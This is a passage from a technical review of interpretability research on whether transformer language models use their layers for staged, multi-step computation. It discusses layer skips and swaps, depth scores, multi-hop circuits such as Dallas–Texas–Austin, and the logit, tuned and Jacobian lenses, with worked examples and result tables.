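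Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention sublayer, and found that later layers compensated for the loss in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts, the later layers overcorrected, adding back more than the head's original effect on the output.

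Researchers found that the final normalisation can make up part of the loss when a component's output is removed, even without a dedicated backup mechanism. Suppose a stream consists of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Normalising the stream to length 1 shrinks the second contribution to 0.8. If a researcher removes the first contribution, the second has length 1 after normalisation, a gain of 25%. If both contributions supported the same answer, this gain offsets part of the loss. A few neurons that respond to the missing output also contributed to the repair.

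Swapping two layers usually changes a transformer's output less than skipping one, but self-repair, where a later layer compensates for a missing one, can reverse this. Suppose the correct answer's score starts at 0, layer 1 always adds 1 to it, and layer 2 adds 1 only if the score is still 0. The final score is 1 in the normal order and also 1 if layer 1 is skipped, but it is 2 if the layers are swapped.

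| How the layers run | Final score |
|---|---|
| In order | 1 |
| Layer 1 skipped | 1 |
| In parallel | 2 |
| Swapped | 2 |

Skipping layer 1 appears harmless, even though layer 2's behaviour depends entirely on layer 1. In the expansion, the cross term cancels layer 2's own contribution, so losing the cross term matters as much as losing a full update. Comparing skips with parallel runs can therefore reveal this kind of dependence.

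In Llama 2 7B, Calvo González and colleagues found that running two neighbouring layers in parallel raised perplexity less than removing one layer. In Lad and colleagues' models, swapping middle layers also did less damage than skipping them. These results suggest that neighbouring layers do not, in general, fully compensate for each other. They may still compensate partially, or a layer further up may compensate, and swapping neighbours would not detect either.

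The effect of skipping a layer also depends on the size of the missing update. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, separated this from the sensitivity of the later layers. In six training runs of the 12-layer Pythia-160m, they skipped one layer at a time, excluding the first and last. A skip changed the top prediction for 29% of tokens early in training and 37% at the end. This increase alone does not show that the rest of the model came to rely more on each layer, because the missing updates could have grown.

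But the updates had grown from 39% to 59% of the stream's size. When Tao and colleagues disturbed the stream by the same relative amount at both points in training, the output changed slightly less at the end. Skipping a layer therefore had a greater effect because the missing update was larger, not because the later layers had become more sensitive. In *OLMo-2 7B*, skips became slightly less harmful during training. As a control, the team also varied the direction of the disturbance, and found no compensation specific to the missing layer.

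Finally, skipping several layers together can do more damage than the sum of skipping each one alone. Garcia removed three layers of GPT-2 Medium one at a time, which raised perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% total of the separate increases. A model that tolerates the loss of any one layer may therefore not tolerate losing several at once.

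## Do later layers build on what earlier layers worked out?

Skips and swaps measure changes in a model's predictions, which can occur even if no later layer used the missing result, because every update also goes straight to the output. To find out whether one layer depends on another, researchers have to measure changes in the later layer's own update. Csordás and colleagues did this and found that the layers in the second half of a large model depend little on each other. Other researchers have traced circuits in which a later layer clearly needs an earlier one's result.

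### How one layer changes another's update

Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and recorded every update. They then ran the prompt again without layer $s$ and measured how much the update of each later layer $\ell$ had changed:

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } \ell = \frac{\|u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|}$$

Here $u_\ell$ is the layer's normal update and $\bar{u}_\ell$ is its update when an earlier layer is skipped. If layer 50 normally adds $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, but adds $(3, 1)$ when layer 30 is skipped, the change has length 3 and the effect is $3/5 = 0.6$.

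Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the updates made by later layers, but this effect dropped around the middle. Skipping a late layer still changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early one. The team concludes that the late layers do important but mostly independent work on the probabilities for the current token.

The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. For much of the first half, updates pointed partly against the existing stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. In the second half they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there.

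The measurements come from only ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of layers, the researchers kept the largest effect at any token across all ten, because a deep computation might need some late layers only rarely. The weak effects in the second half are therefore more convincing, since even the most affected token changed little, but the strong effects in the first half are harder to interpret, because a single unusual token can produce one.

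Weak effects can also arise because late updates in this model are small compared with the stream. If a layer adds a vector 5% as long as the stream, skipping it rotates the next layer's input by at most about 3 degrees. The next layer may then barely respond, even if it is as sensitive to its input as any other. A low score therefore shows that a layer has little influence on later ones, but not that the later ones are insensitive to their input.

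Other Llama 3.1 models and two smaller Qwen 3 models behaved similarly, but Qwen 3 32B did not. Its early layers seemed to work independently of each other at earlier positions, and those from about layer 40 onwards then drew on nearly all of them. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same kind of test to protein models and also found that skipping late layers usually had little effect on the remaining computation.

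### Results that later tokens could use

If a late layer computed something reusable, later positions in the text could use it through attention. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping a layer only up to a certain position and measuring the change at later positions. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

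The architecture makes some decline inevitable, because a layer's output reaches later positions only through the attention of the layers above it, and the top layer has none above it. But a layer in the middle of the stack has about 40 attention sublayers above it, so this does not explain why the effect drops so early.

The team also replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and then they all stopped mattering at about the same point. If the model had worked through the calculation one step at a time, the numbers for the last step should have stayed relevant longer. The result was less clear for a two-hop question, which requires looking up one fact to find another.

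### Do harder problems use later layers?

Staged composition predicts that problems with more steps will need more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues reduced their measurements to a single number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the importance of layer $\ell$, measured by its effect on later positions. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. In a three-layer model with importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 1.67. If the last layer's importance rose to 3, the score would rise to 2.

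The score stayed flat as the mathematics problems in the MATH dataset got harder and as the questions in the MQuAKE dataset required chaining more facts together. There were 20 random examples at each level.

The depth score is an average, so it can stay flat even when harder problems use more layers. If an easy problem relies evenly on layers 10 to 20 and a hard one on layers 5 to 25, both score 15. The score also counts only effects on later positions, so it may largely miss cases where the model combines two facts at the last position of the question to produce the next token.

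*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) looks for the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Among other things, it measures where updates stop opposing the stream and start reinforcing it. The table shows this point as a percentage of total depth for common-sense questions (HellaSwag), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME24).

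| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 61% | 43% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 73% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models use about the same share of their depth whatever their size or the difficulty of the task. In the two larger models, the switch came slightly later for mathematics than for common-sense questions, but no later for competition problems than for school arithmetic. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either, so their better answers probably come from the extra text.

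The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One measure, based on the logit lens, put the effective depth of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at layer 20 for HellaSwag, layer 1 for GSM8K and layer 24 for AIME24. The direction of a layer's update is also only indirect evidence of whether the layer depends on earlier ones, because a layer can reinforce the residual stream while using an earlier result.

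### The same computation, stretched over more layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, or it could spread the same computation over more steps. To test which happens, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's.

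The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Under strict staged composition, the best match would be at the same layer number. The team concludes that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one.

Layers at the two ends of the stack would probably match anyway, because both models start from embeddings of the same tokens and finish with predictions of the same text, so the matches in the middle are more informative. A linear map can predict most of a state while missing a small part that only the larger model computes. The result comes from a single pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

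The additional layers do seem to help. In a regression on 132 open models, depth predicted benchmark performance even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. Layers can apparently improve predictions without forming a longer chain of reasoning.

### Circuits that need their order

The clearest example of one layer building on another is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in how language models, including large ones, learn from examples in the prompt.

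The mechanism takes two attention layers:

1. At the position of "sat", a head in an earlier layer copies in the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "cat". It attends to "sat" and copies it to the output.

Swapping the two layers would disable the circuit, because the second step has nothing to match without the first, but any number of unrelated layers can sit between them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how this circuit forms in a simplified transformer. During training, the weights stayed within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and three dimensions accounted for the circuit's appearance. So a model can learn a dependence between layers while its weights vary within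 only a tiny part of that space.

#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Models can also chain facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a replacement model in which about 30 million "features", many of them recognisable concepts, replace the MLP neurons, then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

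The team tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". This replacement is stronger evidence than the effect of a skip because it changes one intermediate result, and the model then gives the answer implied by that change.

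A model's computation at one position can also affect a much later token. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, and changing them there changed the second line's last word.

Lindsey and colleagues present these cases to show that Claude can chain facts internally, but the cases don't establish how often it does. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. In the Dallas example, a more direct route to "Austin" was active alongside the two-step one.

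#### When the second step comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined similar chains on a larger scale. They generated 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires identifying John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the song title or without the word "performer". They then tested each model on several hundred questions for which it could supply the first fact when asked for it alone.

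The researchers read an intermediate state by copying it into a different prompt that led the model to describe it in words, a method known as Patchscopes. The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable when the model answered correctly. Lennon was readable at the end of the title "Imagine" in the question, and Ono at the question's last token.

| Model | Layers | "John Lennon" readable | "Yoko Ono" readable |
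|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The names stand for the corresponding answers across all the questions. In every model, the intermediate result appeared before the final one, as staged composition requires. The final result became readable between 38% and 51% of the way up the stack. Two-step reasoning can therefore happen almost entirely in the lower half, where Csordás and colleagues found strong dependence, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile.

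The layer numbers may be too low, however. Patchscopes runs the copied state through further layers, which may finish a lookup that the original layers had only begun. The averages also leave out cases in which the method never found the name. For the first hop, these were about half of all cases in several models.

Biran and colleagues suspected that models get some two-step questions wrong because they work out the first step too late. The second lookup then has to happen in the upper layers, where facts available in the lower layers may be missing. To test this, they took questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts, copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and continued the run from there. For 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and on which token's state was copied, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

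A question counted as repaired if any pair of an earlier and a later layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The percentage therefore measures how often some repair exists, not how often a fixed procedure would work. Some repairs may also have come from disturbing a wrong answer rather than from giving the model more layers. The timing evidence is also mixed. In four of the six models, most clearly Llama 3 8B, the first result appeared later on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

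Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a related constraint on later tokens. If a model works out in its sixth layer that "bank" means a river bank, layers 1 to 5 can't use this result at the next token, because information never passes from later layers to earlier ones. This also limits how far a model can reason without writing anything down.

### Evidence that models adapt their depth

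In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests controlled difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. Their own test uses short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the answer is a single token, so all the relevant computation takes place in one pass through the layers.

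The team used the logit lens to find the layer at which the correct relationship became the top prediction. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

This may mean that longer chains require more consecutive steps, but averaging could produce the same delay. Suppose the correct answer needs a lead of 1 to become the top prediction, and each layer after layer 20 adds 0.2 to the lead for an easy story but 0.1 for a hard one. The correct answer becomes the top prediction at layer 25 for the easy story and layer 30 for the hard one, even though no layer uses another's result.

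Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original state at one token and layer at a time to find where information moves between tokens. In the pretrained models, this movement generally began at earlier layers when the story was longer. A model can thus use more layers on a hard problem by starting sooner, and an average such as the depth score may not show this.

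Training on the task made the adaptation clearer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models in two ways:

| | Only attention adjusted, with small additions (LoRA) | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer is readable | About the same for short and long chains | Later for long chains |
| Movement of information between tokens | Over more layers for longer chains | Over more layers for longer chains, and over more of the stack in general |
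| Stories longer than those in training | Still solved well | Performance fell |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

Transformers can therefore learn to use more of their depth for harder problems. The models that did so most clearly could no longer do anything else, so the need to predict all kinds of text may be one reason ordinary models don't. Curth and colleagues also suggest that a model that uses its full depth for ten-step chains has no layers left for fifteen-step chains.

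### Why later layers might do less

Researchers call the weak contribution of late layers the "curse of depth". The most common explanation is that the residual stream grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a late layer would then need an update about as long as the stream itself to overwrite it. Training can enlarge late updates, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero, discourages this.

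In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. Deeper models had higher variance in the final state, and their layers' Jacobians were closer to the identity matrix, which means a layer mostly passes on what it receives. The team then replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer useful if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

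The proportion of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model. By the team's count, the number of effective layers still rose from 12 to 18, and perplexity improved from 13.72 to 13.47. A proportion of 0.75 would give 9 effective layers in the smaller model, not 12, but the number rose either way. The measure doesn't count a layer as useful if its operation is linear, even if it is essential.

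If growth in the stream were the only cause, reducing that growth should always help. Muhtar and colleagues tested this by varying the weight decay in 1.2-billion-parameter models. The causal score in the table is the average effect of skipping a layer on later layers, adjusted for depth.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Causal score | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 81% |
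| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 69% |

The variance of the final state fell throughout, but the causal score rose and then fell. Moderate weight decay was also associated with stronger dependence, even though it limits the large weights that late layers would need to compensate for a growing residual stream. Variance is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Attempts to correct for the growth directly have had mixed results. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which slows the stream's growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this method did not clearly improve the use of depth. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training usually had higher depth scores, so how a model is trained also matters. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while standard pre-norm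 models stopped improving after 256 layers and did worse at 512.

#### The training objective

Language models are trained to predict every token in a text, including many that can't be predicted from what came before. In a list of arithmetic problems, for example, the questions are unpredictable, but the answers follow from them. Csordás and colleagues suspected that models use up layers matching the probabilities of such unpredictable text. They trained small models from scratch on mathematics, some to predict both the questions and the answers, and others to predict only the answers.

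In the few examples inspected by hand, models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers to work them out. Training on only the answers also raised accuracy on a test with longer problems than those in training, from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT, which reuses the same layers. Both the training objective and the architecture therefore seem to matter.

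Fine-tuning an existing model on mathematics changed much less. Csordás and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B and found only marginal differences in how it used its depth. Curth and colleagues saw clear changes after full fine-tuning, possibly because they trained smaller models with a learning rate ten times as high, which changed the models enough to destroy their general language ability.

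#### The residual connection

*DepthBench* provides the most direct evidence that architecture matters. It compares models of ten designs, all with about 400 million parameters, some shallow and wide and others deep and narrow. Two designs clearly benefited from depth: hyper-connections, which use several parallel residual streams, and full attention residuals, the Kimi Team's design in which each layer draws on all earlier outputs.

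| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strong effects on later layers | Costly swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the upper three quarters of the 32-layer models. An effect counts as strong if skipping one layer changes a later update by more than 45%, and a swap counts as harmful if it changes the loss by more than 15%. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the differences between the designs are large. All the models have similar numbers of parameters, so size alone can't explain the gain from depth.

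Strong dependence between layers is not an advantage in itself. VGG image networks failed when any layer was missing, which made them fragile rather than better at composition. In *DepthBench*, greater dependence was associated with lower loss, but the experiments do not show that one caused the other.

Variants of these designs that use less memory or train more stably lost much of the benefit. Block attention residuals, which group earlier outputs to save memory, did best at 20 layers. In the 32-layer version, the first eight layers gave almost no weight to each other's output, so they did little more than process the embedding repeatedly. Constrained hyper-connections did best at 24 layers, and their parallel streams became nearly identical. Even unconstrained hyper-connections showed no clear gain from depth at 1.6 billion parameters, where they were harder to train.

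### A few strong links among many weak ones

Llama 3.1 70B has 3,160 pairs of layers, and a two-step circuit may need a strong link in only one of them. Csordás and colleagues saw signs of such links when they removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and left everything in between unchanged. Most pairs showed little direct effect, but a few, often of layers far apart, showed a strong one. Some distant layers can therefore depend on each other even if most neighbouring layers are loosely coupled.

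A circuit can also determine the answer while changing an update only slightly. Suppose a layer writes an update of length 1, and a part of length 0.2, perpendicular to the rest, carries the answer "Austin". If that part disappears because the earlier result "Texas" is missing, the update changes by only 20%, well below the threshold in *DepthBench*. The answer depends entirely on that part, even though the rest of the update, with length about 0.98, may consist of small corrections that need no earlier result.

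Averages over ordinary text can also hide circuits that require a fixed order, because only a few tokens may need them. The inverse relation between loss and depth that Liu and colleagues attribute to averaging could therefore describe most of what the layers do even if such circuits exist. The choice of test matters for the same reason. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that when layers were removed, the early ones mattered most for likelihood and retrieval, but the middle and deep ones were essential for reasoning and generating text.

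Researchers therefore have to test each answer separately to find out whether it depends on an earlier result. Replacing the intermediate result "Texas" with "California" and getting "Sacramento" shows that the answer depends on that result. They could not have learned this from a layer's average effect or its position in the stack.

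## Does the logit lens show a model forming its answer?

Claims about when a model reaches an answer often rest on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It turns the residual stream after any layer into a list of likely next tokens. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these lists can look like a record of the model forming one answer and then replacing it with another. Whether they are depends on how later layers use the intermediate states.

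### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A transformer normally applies its final normalisation and output matrix only to the last state, $h_L$. The logit lens applies them to the state after layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

The model's output depends on $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting those later updates to zero.

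In an invented example, a four-layer model completes "The capital of Illinois is" with one of two tokens, Chicago (the largest city) or Springfield (the correct answer). The residual stream has two entries. Normalisation rescales it to length 1, and the output matrix multiplies each entry by 5 to give the scores for Chicago and Springfield.

| After layer | Residual stream | Normalised | Scores | Chicago | Springfield |
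|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.0, 3.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | (12, 5) | (0.92, 0.38) | 4.6, 1.9 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | (8, 15) | (0.47, 0.88) | 2.4, 4.4 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | (7, 24) | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.4, 4.8 | 3% | 97% |

Without normalisation, the two scores after layer 4 would differ by 85 instead of 3.4, and the lens would show near-certainty just because the stream vector had grown longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, omits normalisation from its formula for the lens.

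The change in the top token between layers 2 and 3 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have first produced Chicago as its answer and then corrected it. Or layers 1 and 2 may use the first entry to represent "somewhere in Illinois", which layer 3 then uses to look up the capital. In that case, the lens would still print "Chicago" at 94%, although no layer had represented Chicago as the answer.

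### Why early readings fail

The two accounts differ in what the first entry means after layer 2. The logit lens assumes that the entry already has the meaning it will have at the output matrix, which requires the remaining layers to share coordinates. How well this works varies between models. In GPT-2, the readings approach the final answer fairly steadily. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings made no sense before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that kept the model's last layer.

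The logit lens can fail at an early layer even if the information is there. Later layers may add roughly the same vector on every input, and the output matrix may depend on that constant, which the lens leaves out. Directions in the residual stream also change meaning with depth. In Pythia 12B, two entries of the stream with very large variation appear at layer 4 and dominate comparisons between layers. Even with those entries removed, the statistics of the states diverge smoothly as the distance between layers grows.

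Sometimes attention has not yet brought in the information needed for the answer from the rest of the sentence. In a model that uses the same embedding table for input and output, the logit lens will tend to decode a barely changed embedding as the input token.

Missing constants and drifting directions make the lens favour some tokens on every text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the readings over many texts and compared them with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. The team argues that one can't treat such readings as beliefs updated on new evidence, because a rational observer's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction.

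In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt rejects the idea that the architecture justifies the lens. People often call the residual stream linear because each state is a sum of updates, but Hewitt argues that this property is of very little use to researchers. If they add a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10, $v$ is still part of the sum at layer 20, but layers 11 to 20 now receive different inputs and produce different updates.

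For example, suppose the state is a single number $x$ and a later layer adds $\max(0, x-1)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the result from 0 to 1, but raising $x$ from 1 to 2 raises it from 1 to 3. The effect of adding 1 to $x$ therefore depends on the starting value of $x$.

Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections is "linear" in a trivial sense, since we can write its state as a sum in which the latest layer has weight 1 and all others have weight 0. The output scores, however, are linear in the last, normalised state. Hewitt allows that residual connections may make it easier to learn functions in which additions carry through predictably, but says that experiments have to show that each method works.

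### What the tuned lens adds

The tuned lens is Belrose and colleagues' remedy for the missing constants and the drifting directions. They train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and leave the model itself unchanged:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

The vector can represent the average of the missing updates, and the matrix translates one layer's directions into those the output matrix uses. Training minimises the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final prediction. The resulting readings were much less biased than those of the logit lens and had much lower perplexity in every model family tested.

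The training target can also make the tuned lens show an answer before the model has computed it. In the Illinois example, whenever the state after layer 2 is (12, 5), the final state is (7, 24), so a translator that maps the first vector to the second meets its target perfectly. The tuned lens then assigns 97% to Springfield after layer 2, where the logit lens assigns 94% to Chicago. If layer 3 looks up the capital, the translator has performed that lookup one layer before the model does.

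Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens on the model's own predictions rather than on correct answers, so that training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model lacks. The lens can still learn to predict what the model computes only in later layers. For a model with 4,096 entries in its residual stream, each of the lens's matrices contains about 17 million numbers, enough to store many associations between a state and its eventual answer. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

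A newer method tries to correct the coordinates without this side effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained translator with an average Jacobian:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

Here $J_\ell$ measures how a small change in the state after layer $\ell$ changes the final state at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the company's request, explains how this differs from a trained translator. The translator finds whatever is usually present at the last layer when a given state occurs earlier, including results that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of slightly increasing what the state already contains, by too little to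 set off much further computation.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is noisy for roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers it often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" while the model is counting to five. Its readings switch to the next token only in the last few layers. If these readings are right, many middle-layer states are not provisional answers and may not contain a next-token prediction for a lens to find.

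The method's advantage may depend on the model. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But GPT-2 is the model family where the logit lens already worked, so there was less to correct.

### Three claims that one plot can suggest

Suppose a lens shows "Springfield" as the top token at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. A reader might conclude that the state contains the answer, that the model would give this answer if it stopped there, or that the last 12 layers build on it. Each of these claims needs its own test.

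| Claim about layer 20 | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The answer can be decoded | Train a decoder on some prompts and test it on others, with shuffled labels as a control |
| The model would give it if stopped | Remove layers 21 to 32 and apply the final normalisation and output matrix |
| Later layers rely on it | Replace the encoded answer with a different one, run layers 21 to 32, and check whether their updates change to match |

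The logit lens performs the stopping test by definition, but the tuned lens does not, because it adds a translator that the model lacks. Ordinary models are not trained to stop at layer 20, so the output from stopping there may have little to do with how the model normally uses that layer's state. Whether stopping early is a good way to save computation is a separate question.

Decoding is the weakest of the three claims, because a state can hold a great deal of information that the current answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and told them to reply in one word. Simple classifiers could read the colours and materials of background objects from the residual stream with nearly perfect accuracy, although the researchers hadn't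 asked about them. Much of the information about the image also survived in the tuned-lens readings for "yes" and "no".

As with skipped layers, a change in the output doesn't prove that later layers rely on an answer, because the answer also reaches the output directly. In the Illinois example, a researcher might swap the two entries after layer 3, changing the state from (8, 15) to (15, 8).

| What layer 4 does after the swap | Its update | Final state | Springfield |
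|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | (−1, 9) | (14, 17) | 66% |
| Strengthens whichever answer is ahead | (9, −1) | (24, 7) | 3% |

Springfield falls from 97% to 66% even if the swap does not change layer 4's update. A researcher can subtract this direct part of the effect or look at layer 4's update itself.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's own state and ran the remaining layers. The two effects were strongly correlated across directions (0.89), and every direction that was important for the lens was also important for the model. So the lens was decoding something that affects the model's output. But the measured effect includes the direct route to the output through the residual stream,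 so the result doesn't show that later layers use the decoded prediction as a prediction.

Swapping an intermediate result gives better evidence, as it did when "California" replaced "Texas" in the earlier Dallas example. Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps with the Jacobian lens. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, for instance, a model has to get from champagne to France and then to Paris. The review reports that in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate result changed answers more effectively than swapping the final answer. The direct route can't easily explain this, because "France" is not the token the model is about to produce. In the reviewer's own reproduction with Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts. (Swaps made after a model has already committed to an answer raise problems of their own.)

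### Does each layer improve the prediction?

Belrose and colleagues view transformers as performing "iterative inference", in which each layer slightly improves a prediction already in the residual stream. The perplexity of tuned-lens readings falls steadily from layer to layer, which seems to support this view.

That evidence is weaker than it appears, because each layer gets its own translator. Suppose an image network finds edges in its early layers, then shapes, then faces. Separate classifiers trained on each layer would also make better and better guesses about the picture, even though the network was building new features and had no early guess to improve. If the layers of a transformer revise one prediction, a single translator should work for all of them. In Pythia 12B, translators transferred to nearby layers with only a modest loss, but the loss tended to grow with distance. The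 stream may therefore carry something like a running prediction across a few layers at a time, in a format that slowly changes.

Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018) proposed a more direct test, originally for image networks. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss from applying the output matrix straight to a state $h$, and $u_j$ the update of layer $j$. Then, for small updates,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} u_j \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{j-1})$$

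The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If every layer improves the prediction, its update should point at least slightly against the gradient, making the cosine between them negative. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the cosine was consistently negative, especially in the last part of the network.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but random vectors of the same dimension would rarely exceed 0.0006. So the tendency is real but small. At a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest has no first-order effect on the current prediction. It could be noise, corrections to other things, or results that a later layer will need. Iterative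 inference therefore describes part of what the layers do, and staged composition could also be taking place.

#### Guesses that may come from the lens

Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern they call guess-then-refine. In early layers, the top predictions are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context.

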